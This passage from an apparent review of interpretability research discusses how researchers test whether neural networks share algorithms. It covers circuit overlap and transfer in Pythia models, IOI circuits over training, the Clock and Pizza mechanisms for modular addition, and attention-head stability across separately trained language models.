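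The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. But *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that researchers in both neuroscience and deep learning have questioned the assumption of linearity. Some neuroscientists suspect that arbitrary linear maps are too permissive, and others that they are needlessly restrictive. According to the same paper, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, but there were nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols, and features in language models that need several directions at once. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. This evidence is compatible with the lack of known cases in pretrained language models, because a concept that a classifier can recover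 only nonlinearly need not be a variable that the model uses.

Even a lack of known nonlinear cases would be a weak reason to allow only linear maps, because researchers who search mainly with linear methods will mostly find linear variables. Sutter and colleagues admit that the close match between linear maps and the model's performance inclines them toward linearity, but they say they cannot formally justify this. They also found cases in which a linear map scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so linear maps may contribute some of the solution too. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they offer no rule for doing so.

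Controls and tests on new kinds of input can catch some empty alignments. If a map does as well on a network with random weights as on the trained one, its score is not evidence about what the network learned. In the IOI experiment, the nonlinear maps worked on sentences that were not in their training data, so they had not just memorized sentences. But when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy dropped sharply. This drop leaves open whether the model uses the same algorithm for the new names, because the map may have failed even though the algorithm stayed the same.

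## Do different circuits in one model mean different algorithms?

To find out whether a model processes two kinds of input alike, researchers often extract a circuit for each kind and compare them. If the circuits consist of different heads and connections, researchers need a further test before concluding that the model runs a different algorithm on each kind, because several circuits can reproduce one behavior.

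### Overlap and transfer

The usual way to measure sameness of parts is to count what two circuits have in common. Researchers count either nodes, which are the heads and MLPs, or edges, which are the connections through which one component reads what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The most common score, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

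J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common score 60/140, or about 0.43. The score can mislead when the circuits differ in size. If a circuit of 50 edges lies entirely inside one of 100, the score is only 0.5.

A transfer test shows whether the differences matter. Researchers take the circuit they found on the first kind of input and run it on the second. The circuit's edges carry their normal activations, while every other edge carries activations from a corrupted input, which lacks the information needed for the answer. If this circuit does as well as the one found on the second kind of input, its parts are enough for both kinds.

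A failed transfer is evidence that the two kinds of input depend on at least partly different parts, but the model may still use the same algorithm for both, with different heads carrying out its steps. The algorithms may also differ even when the transfer succeeds, because the same heads could carry out different steps for each kind of input.

### Copying rare and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the task fixed and changed only the words. Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again. The correct continuation is the target, because it followed those five words the first time. The researchers sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text, from about 2 to about 100 occurrences per million tokens, and matched the bands for word length.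 They took all the words in a prompt from one band. A fifth condition, the control, mixed words from all four bands, weighted toward the more frequent ones.

The researchers studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they generated three sets of prompts, or draws, and extracted a circuit from each, for a total of 75 circuits. The extraction program, ACDC, starts with the whole network and deletes an edge whenever corrupting it hardly changes the model's output. The four larger models copied correctly at least 92.9% of the time in every condition. The smallest did so only 30% to 67% of the time, so its results are less reliable.

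The models seem to have specialized circuits, judging by how little the circuits overlap. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.37, and on average only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in all five conditions. The circuits for rare words were also larger, containing 3.2% of the network's edges, compared with 2.5% for the most common words.

However, two circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more, at 0.39. Across the five models, same-band pairs scored only 0.013 to 0.032 higher than pairs from different bands. This difference is statistically reliable, so word frequency influences which edges ACDC selects, but most of the variation appears even when only the draw changes.

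Redundancy may explain why. Suppose either of two edges alone can carry some piece of information. Deleting the first changes little, so ACDC removes it. It then keeps the second, because deleting that one too would lose the information. Small differences between prompts can determine which edge ACDC keeps, even though the intact model has both. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a known example of this redundancy.

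In the transfer tests, the circuits were largely interchangeable. Those from the largest model averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others, and the gap in the other models was also only two or three percentage points. A second extraction method chose largely different edges, but its circuits had no consistent advantage on their own band either.

The loss behind these averages is one-sided. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the larger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones. That is plausible, but it means rare words need some parts that a circuit found on common words may lack.

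They also tested the edges that differ between circuits. In the largest model, keeping only the edges common to all five conditions gave just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding band-specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. The share that transferred was 81% in the smallest model and 93% to 96% in the other three.

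Bayat Makou and colleagues define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition. But in all five models, the gain in their test equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, which suggests that the test added every edge outside the core. If so, it is another form of the transfer test for whole circuits. The edges that really occurred in only one condition seem to be mostly noise, because about nine in ten appeared in just one of the three draws.

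A larger core, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The shared parts include the heads that researchers already associate with copying. Previous-token heads mark each word with the word before it. Induction heads then find the earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In the largest model, all 25 heads with this copying pattern are in even the strict core. This is better evidence for a common algorithm than transfer alone, because it concerns what the shared parts do.

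Interchange interventions gave a similar result. When the researchers swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands, the output in the four larger models followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. But the researchers made the swaps at the layer where they worked best, which was the last layer in two of these models and the third from last in the other two. The model may already have computed its answer by then, and a swap would transfer that answer however the model had computed it. The result therefore supports the claim that each model encodes answers the same way across bands more than the claim that it computes them the same way.

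The models did settle on their predictions later for rare words than for common ones, after 78% to 90% of their layers rather than 61% to 72%. Nobody knows what causes the delay, but it is compatible with a single algorithm that takes more layers to reach an answer on rare words.

A smaller study of grammar supports the main finding. The models had to follow phrases like "The curtains near the scaffold" with "are", even though the nearer noun is singular. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted another 75 circuits and based their main comparison on three bands matched for word length. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit of band-specific edges transferred to other bands, and the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only one of the five models showed a statistically significant advantage, 1.9 points, for circuits tested on their own band. Circuits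 for rare words were not consistently larger in this task, and the one-sided loss ran in the opposite direction in four of the five models. This is consistent with circuit size explaining the loss. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions for this task.

### Would the tests have found a real difference?

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task with two known algorithms. Each prompt begins with one of two cue tokens, continues with six random tokens, and ends with a repetition of one of the six. Under the first cue, the model must find the final token's earlier occurrence and output the token that followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the earlier tokens and look up the final one in a fixed table that it memorized during training. Two prompts that differ only in the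 cue can have different correct answers.

They trained ten small transformers on this task, and seven learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, they checked whether the two rules depended on different parts of each model. In one model, ablating the attention heads in the upper three of its four layers reduced copying from 100% to 0% and left recall at 100%. Ablating the MLPs in the same layers reduced recall to 20% and left copying at 99%. Six of the seven models passed this check, but in the other, recall also depended on attention.

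The tests then found a clear difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.79 across draws and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other, and on average they slightly reduced accuracy. The copying prompts with rare and common words produced no comparable failure.

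The control shows that the tests can detect a large difference in small networks whose two routes run through different types of component, but not that they would detect a subtle difference in a pretrained language model. For the copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that they had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. These disappear under zero ablation, which also ruins the larger models' accuracy. Under mean ablation, they grow to between 5 and 7 points in the three largest models but are no longer statistically significant.

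The evidence for "same parts" in the copying task covers heads, MLPs and their connections, but not token positions or the features inside components. ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at all token positions at once, so a circuit can transfer even if the model uses the edge at one place in the prompt for rare words and at another for common words. The researchers also did not examine features, and a head might pass on one feature for rare words and a different one for common words. Neither overlap nor transfer would reveal this, because both treat the connection as a single item. One study of IOI found that the same head carried different signals under different sentence templates, so such differences can occur.

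The result also depends on whether a circuit is evaluated by its components or by its individual connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including those the extraction program deleted. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the strict core, its accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. Keeping the deleted connections can make an incomplete circuit look complete, and it makes a transfer test too easy to pass.

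### Variants of one task on which transfer fails

Transfer is much less reliable when more than the wording changes. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two. They compared 136 pairs of variants across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded the noise in their measurements. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86, and in neither in 7.

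Transfer depended heavily on the task. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence, the task most similar to copying words from a list, transferred in both directions, but only 3 of the 21 IOI pairs did. The criterion was also stricter than an average over conditions. Under it, the copying circuits of the largest Pythia model might count as transferring in only one direction, because of the 20-point gap between the two directions.

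Overlap was a poor predictor of transfer. Median edge similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer. Even 0.45 is higher than the 0.37 between bands in the largest Pythia model, whose circuits mostly did transfer. The two studies extracted their circuits differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they still make it hard to choose a level of overlap below which the algorithms must differ.

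One of the clearest failures occurred in entity binding, a task where the prompt lists objects and boxes ("The key is in box D, the rose is in box C") and then asks what one of the boxes contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list recovered 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened steadily with distance in the list. Rai and colleagues interpret failures like this as evidence of different mechanisms within one task. The parts clearly differ to some extent, but the model could still follow the same steps for both questions, such as finding the box and then retrieving its object, with different heads for early and late positions.

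A circuit can also pass a transfer test because it contains two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B from an equal mix of addition problems and entity-binding questions. It recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on entity binding, at least as much as the circuits extracted for each task alone. But those separate circuits failed on each other's task, and 98% of the mixed circuit's edges were also in at least one of them. Transfer is therefore informative only if the circuit comes from a single kind of input and is small enough to leave out parts that the other kind would need. Apart from its control, the copying study largely meets both conditions. Each of its frequency-specific circuits came from one frequency band, and in the four larger models, most of these circuits contained well under an eighth of the network's edges.

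### Heads that come and go during training

The parts of a model that perform a task can also change during training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) examines circuits extracted from Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million model, head 6 in layer 4 began to act as a Name Mover Head for the IOI task after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over its role, and performance remained stable.

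To find out whether the algorithm had changed as well, they first worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training. It resembles the one in GPT-2 small, except that the Name Mover Heads have help from copy suppression heads, which lower the score of the repeated name. The researchers then built one measure for each of three steps:

1. How much of the model's performance depends on the Name Mover and copy suppression heads?
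2. How much of the influence on the Name Mover Heads comes from the S-Inhibition Heads?
3. How much of the influence on the S-Inhibition Heads comes from heads that detect repetition?

Each measure is a ratio. For the second, they ablated the S-Inhibition Heads only along the path through the Name Mover Heads, then divided the resulting drop in logit difference by the drop from ablating everything earlier in the network that feeds the Name Mover Heads. If the drops were 1.8 and 3, for example, the score would be 60%. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads in each role again, based on how the heads behaved and whether ablating them hurt performance, so the measures follow the roles even when the heads change.

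Once the circuit had formed, the scores stayed stable in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with no sharp shifts when heads changed roles. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. This is good evidence that the three steps stayed the same while the heads performing them changed. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because the measures are based on the circuit at the end of training, and a score of 50% or 60% leaves much of the influence unexplained. Tigges and colleagues also found that the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate-token heads that appear in the other models. They caution that more complex tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

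Later work makes some of the apparent turnover less certain. Tigges and colleagues also tracked the Jaccard similarity of circuit nodes over training and found many fluctuations, especially in small models. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this study compared whole heads and did not test whether the structural variation affected function. They also found that circuits extracted repeatedly from an unchanged model vary, which suggests that part of the fluctuation could be noise. The evidence for turnover among Name Mover Heads is stronger because it includes the measured behavior of individual heads, not only their membership in a circuit. Sun and Toneva found high Congruity scores between Pythia models of different sizes, which independently supports the conclusion about scale.

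### Two ways to get stuck in a loop

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) reports a case in which the same output seems to come from different computations. Language models sometimes fall into a loop, repeating a phrase over and over. The researchers gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary texts and let them continue with the most probable token each time. The 1.4-billion-parameter model fell into a loop on 82% of the texts. For each loop, the researchers made a second prompt containing only the repeated phrase, written twice. The model continued this prompt with the same loop, so its output was identical in the two conditions.

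After ordinary text, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start, but when the context contained only the repeated phrase, the probability began low and rose steeply as the phrase recurred.

The attention heads also contributed differently in the two conditions. Mahaut and Franzon trained a mapping from each head's output to the vocabulary to measure whether the head favored the token that would continue the loop or the most likely alternative. Two heads favored the loop in both conditions, but after ordinary text they did so only once the phrase had occurred about twice. Head 12 in layer 8 favored the loop after ordinary text and the alternative after the doubled phrase, and head 2 in layer 10 was active almost only after the doubled phrase. Most heads contributed a little after ordinary text, whereas after the doubled phrase a few contributed strongly and some favored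 the alternative.

The loops also behaved differently when the model chose at random among its most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one. After several repetitions, loops that began with a doubled phrase mostly kept the same words, while those that began with ordinary text often continued as loops but with different words.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that at least partly independent mechanisms sustain the repetition, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the study as an example of genuine specialization. The evidence is suggestive but less direct than in the two-cue task, because Mahaut and Franzon neither ablated heads nor ran a transfer test. A head's output can favor a token even if the model would produce that token without the head. The contrast was also weaker in the 70-million-parameter model, which relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions.

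Stronger evidence would resemble that from the two-cue task, where ablating one group of components destroyed copying but spared recall, ablating another did the reverse, and circuits for one rule failed on the other. For repetition, ablating the heads specific to doubled phrases would have to stop loops after doubled phrases but not loops after ordinary text, and ablating the heads specific to ordinary text would have to have the opposite effect. This would establish that the two kinds of loop depend on different parts. To establish that the algorithms differ, researchers would also have to show that the two groups of heads compute different things. In the two-cue task, this was clear from the start because the rules give different answers to the same six tokens. The two kinds of loop have identical outputs, so researchers would have to look for a difference in the intermediate values. For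 example, one group might pass on the position of the earlier phrase and the other its general subject.

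## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same algorithm?

Training starts from random weights, so two networks that learn the same task from the same data end up with different weights. Their algorithms may also differ, and researchers have studied this question most closely for addition modulo a number, which works like counting hours on a clock. Modulo 12, for example, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count returns to 0 after 11. The task is so small that researchers can run a network on every possible input, but they still disagree about whether the networks that learn it use one algorithm or several.

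### Adding by rotating

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reverse-engineers a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and got nearly all the others right.

The network places numbers on a circle. If *p* is the modulus and *k* is a whole number called the frequency, the number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. Its coordinates are (cos *wa*, sin *wa*). At frequency 1 the numbers follow each other around the circle in the usual order. At frequency 2 each step covers twice the angle, so they land in a different order. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and a full turn of the circle takes care of the modulus. Since the network has only coordinates to work with, it needs two trigonometric identities:

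cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* · cos *wb* − sin *wa* · sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* · cos *wb* + cos *wa* · sin *wb*.

A third identity gives each candidate answer *c* a score, which contributes to its logit:

cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) · cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) · sin *wc*.

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct sum. The output weights already contain cos *wc* and sin *wc* for every *c*, so this last step is only a weighted sum.

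Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. At frequency 1, *w* is 51.4 degrees, 3 sits at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 sits at (−0.22, −0.97). The first two identities give

(−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62

(0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.78,

and (0.62, 0.78) is the position of 1. The scores of the seven candidates are as follows.

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
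| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbors. With three, it scores 3.5 higher than the next-best answer, because the second-highest-scoring answers differ from one frequency to another.

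The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing those frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether other networks use it too. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention, where the input determines how much each position contributes, with fixed attention, which always weighs both numbers equally. The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*, which ordinary attention can do because it can multiply one input-dependent quantity by another. Fixed attention can only add.

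The network with fixed attention turned out to use a different procedure, which they called the Pizza. It averages the two positions, which gives the midpoint between them:

(cos *wa* + cos *wb*)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)

(sin *wa* + sin *wb*)/2 = cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) · sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2).

The last factors in the two lines are the coordinates of a point on the circle at half the angle of the sum. The other factor is the same in both lines and depends only on the difference between the inputs. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the center whose direction depends on *a* + *b*, at a distance of |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| from the center. It is on the circle when the two numbers are at the same point, and at the center, where it has no direction, when they are at opposite points.

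The network still has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy for the MLP, whose neurons replace negative numbers with zero (an operation called ReLU). The score of a candidate is then approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The second factor is 1 for the right answer, so the product equals the first factor. A Pizza network therefore gives the right answer a lower score when its inputs are far apart on the circle. Four sums that all equal 1 modulo 7 show the pattern.

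| Sum | Clock, any frequency | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 | Pizza, frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

Zhong and colleagues found this dependence when they deleted all but one circle from each trained network. The fixed-attention network fell to 32.8% accuracy and failed completely at certain differences between the inputs. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the fixed-attention network reached 91.4% and the ordinary one 100%. For each isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%.

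Two measures make it possible to classify many networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a small change to each input's embedding, the vector that represents a number, would affect a logit. The effects match in the Pizza, because both inputs enter through their average, but generally differ in the Clock, where the effect of changing *a* depends on *b* and vice versa. The fixed-attention network scored 99% and the ordinary one 33%. Distance irrelevance divides the spread of the correct logit among input pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs, so it is near 0 if the difference determines the logit. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

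Zhong and colleagues then trained networks whose attention ranged from fixed to ordinary. The Pizza dominated when attention was closer to fixed, and the Clock when it was closer to ordinary. The transition was fairly sharp, and it shifted as the networks got wider. All the networks in this comparison were 100% accurate on held-out sums, so no one could tell the two kinds apart by their answers.

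These results cover only networks that put the numbers on clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers did so, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The disagreement may come partly from Zhong and colleagues' strict filter, which required the main directions of the embedding to be almost pure waves. Even so, "the algorithm for modular addition" describes many networks, but not all of them.

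### A parallel dispute about permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements that can be combined and undone according to fixed rules. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two elements means applying one reordering after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network turns the elements *a* and *b* into matrices and multiplies them. To score each candidate answer *c*, it multiplies that product by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and adds up the diagonal of the result. This total is largest when *c* is the right answer. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure reduces to the trigonometry above.

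Several families of matrices would work for a group, much as several frequencies work for modular addition. The main network for five objects used two families, which together explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits. But how many families a network learned, which ones, and in what order varied between runs. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the principle recurs but the features and circuits that implement it are partly arbitrary.

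Dashiell Stander and co-workers (2024) reached a different conclusion about permutations. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, Stander's group trained networks under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. One example of a coset is the set of all reorderings that move the first object to third place. McCracken and colleagues treat this finding as refuting the matrix account, but they have a stake in the matter because their own theory is built on cosets.

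The two accounts are mathematically close. In a grid that represents a reordering, a 1 marks the place each object moves to, and each cell records whether the reordering belongs to a particular coset. One of the two matrix families in Chughtai and colleagues' network is the same grid in other coordinates, with a redundant dimension removed. Finding either matrix entries or coset membership in a network is therefore weak evidence against the other account. To decide between the accounts, researchers have to find out how the network combines these quantities.

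### One algorithm behind the Clock and the Pizza?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us split a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. For example, because 91 is 7 × 13, we can add 50 and 51 modulo 91 by adding them modulo 7 and modulo 13. Modulo 7, the inputs are 1 and 2, so the sum is 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, so the sum is 10. The numbers that equal 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that equal 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10, so the sum modulo 91 is 10.

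This doesn't work for 59 or 113, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace sets of numbers that share a remainder with sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle, which they call approximate cosets. In the first table, the candidates with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1; 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2; and 1, 3 and 6 at frequency 3. Only 1 is in all three sets. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and the network adds up the scores to find the candidate whose score is positive at every frequency.

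The theory also covers how many frequencies a network needs. In a simplified model with *m* randomly chosen frequencies and modulus *n*, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δ*m*, with a probability of at least ρ, if

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this requires four frequencies for a modulus of 59 and six for a modulus of 590. The required number grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and the trained networks followed this pattern closely over several orders of magnitude.

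McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers under many settings. They then replaced the values feeding into each neuron with simple waves in *a* and *b*. In the MLPs, this could preserve 100% accuracy in every layer. In the transformers, it worked for the first layer, but later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding were the one exception to the logarithmic pattern. They used about *n*/2 frequencies, and the researchers don't know why.

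The evidence for approximate cosets is weaker than it looks. The paper proves that first-layer neurons of this form are active only on approximate cosets, but according to its appendix, the definition is so broad that any sinusoidal neuron would satisfy the theorem. The experiments therefore mainly show that neurons respond sinusoidally to the inputs, which Zhong and colleagues had already reported for both the Clock and the Pizza. With modulus 66, the networks favored frequencies that give exact cosets. This result is more specific to the theory, since one would expect it if the networks do something similar to the remainder method when the modulus allows it.

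In a second paper, largely the same group goes further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of transformer are alike even in the details. They model the value that enters a first-layer neuron, before ReLU, as

cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that training determines. If φ equals ψ in every neuron of one frequency, those neurons together contain exactly the midpoint of the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the neurons hold the positions of *a* and *b* separately. Neither case produces the Clock's point on the rim.

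The shifts were nearly equal across hundreds of trained networks, with both fixed and ordinary attention. The researchers also downloaded a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found the same disc of midpoints and neuron activity that depended on *a* − *b*. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

Their own appendix suggests that this conclusion is too strong. The distance between the two kinds of transformer on gradient symmetricity was 0.78, where zero means identical distributions, and the paper's table labels this a very strong difference. On the other measure from Zhong and colleagues, the distance was 0.21. Neither measure separated every pair of networks. The appendix also reports that some first-layer neurons in the ordinary transformers respond to *a* + *b* directly, because attention does a little of the multiplication.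 Most plausibly, pure Clock and pure Pizza are the ends of a range, and ordinary transformers are closer to the Pizza than Zhong and colleagues thought.

This is compatible with most of what Nanda and colleagues found. They read cos *w*(*a* + *b*) from the MLP's activations after ReLU, whereas the disc of midpoints appears before ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products of waves, so a network can contain midpoints at one stage and the angle of the sum at the next. Researchers still disagree about how much of the multiplication happens in attention and how much in the MLP.

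### How much detail the word "algorithm" carries

McCracken and colleagues suggest, as a "retrospective lens", that the solution their networks share belongs to Marr's computational level. That would make the agreement between networks almost trivial, because at that level every network that adds correctly modulo 59 does the same thing, including one that has memorized all 3,481 sums. But a memorizing network has no frequencies and intersects no sets, so it does not implement the approximate remainder method. The method describes how a network gets the answer, so it is better understood as a coarse description at the algorithmic level.

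Much of the dispute, then, is about what "algorithm" means. Nanda, Chughtai, Zhong and their respective colleagues use it for what the network does with a single frequency or family of matrices. McCracken and colleagues use it for the whole network's strategy, and compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their to-do lists differently. As with the versions of Euclid's method, whether we count one algorithm or two depends on what we want to predict.

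The coarse description supports several predictions that hold for both Clock and Pizza. The number of frequencies should grow slowly with the modulus, and removing the ones a network relies on should ruin its performance. If only one frequency remains, wrong answers should mostly be neighbors of the right answer on that frequency's circle.

Predicting which sums are most vulnerable to noise requires the finer description. In a Pizza network, noise should cause the most errors when the inputs are nearly opposite on the circles the network uses, whereas in a Clock network the difference between the inputs should not matter. Activation patching would also affect the two networks differently. Suppose a researcher copies the output of the attention layer from a run on 4 + 4 into a run on 3 + 5, modulo 7. In a Clock network, nothing should change, because both sums are 1. In a Pizza network, the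 answer should stay the same, but its score at frequency 1 should rise from 0.62 to 1.

The way a network is described can also make one algorithm look like two. Earlier studies of multiplication modulo a prime found that networks used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a procedure unlike the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the researchers' choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which equals 5 modulo 7. When the numbers are arranged by these exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network multiplies by adding exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometry in a very different kind of network, an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures.

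### Language models trained separately

Researchers have not analyzed any language model as thoroughly as these small networks, so the evidence from language models concerns parts more than algorithms. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares transformers that have the same architecture but started from different random weights. Attention heads in the middle layers had the least similar representations across runs, and heads diverged more in deeper models. In the deeper layers, the unstable heads mattered more than others in the same layer. Weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable.

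The residual stream was comparatively stable. We would expect this if different heads carry out the same steps and write similar results to the stream, but different steps could also produce similar totals.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared models that differ in more than their starting weights. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are conventional transformers trained on different texts, while OLMoE sends each token through 8 of 64 sub-networks. Xu ran each model on 500 IOI prompts, and all three gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject at least 99.6% of the time. Xu then grouped heads by what they attend to, ablated each group, and measured the percentage-point change in how often the model's top prediction was correct.

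| Ablated heads | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Name Mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads mattered most in each model. In OLMoE, ablating random heads from the same layers as the Name Movers lowered performance by only 0.5 points on average, so the effect was specific to the Name Movers. In Pythia, ablating the same previous-token heads did not affect the model's ability to complete a date range with a later year, so the damage was also fairly specific.

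The table understates the importance of the S-Inhibition Heads in OLMoE. Ablating them did not change the top prediction, but it cut the average lead of the indirect object over the subject from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, the Name Mover Heads seemed useless on their own, but ablating them together with the S-Inhibition Heads made the model slightly favor the subject. Both results suggest that the three models share more of the mechanism than the list of most important heads implies.

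Xu may also have tested different heads from Tigges and colleagues, who traced most of Pythia's performance on this task to Name Mover and copy suppression heads. Xu chose heads by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues chose them partly by whether ablating them hurt performance. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the indirect object on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3% on very similar sentences. Xu's other figures are less reliable until someone explains this gap.

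Xu extends the comparison to three more tasks and concludes that no two of the twelve task-model combinations rely mainly on the same group of heads with a comparable effect. That seems overstated, because previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE when the models had to recall which city a person lives in. Ablating those heads lowered performance by 32 and 38 points, respectively. The low Congruity scores between GPT-2 and Pythia are more direct evidence that model families differ in how they solve the IOI task, though those scores have their own confounds.

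### From two networks to two inputs

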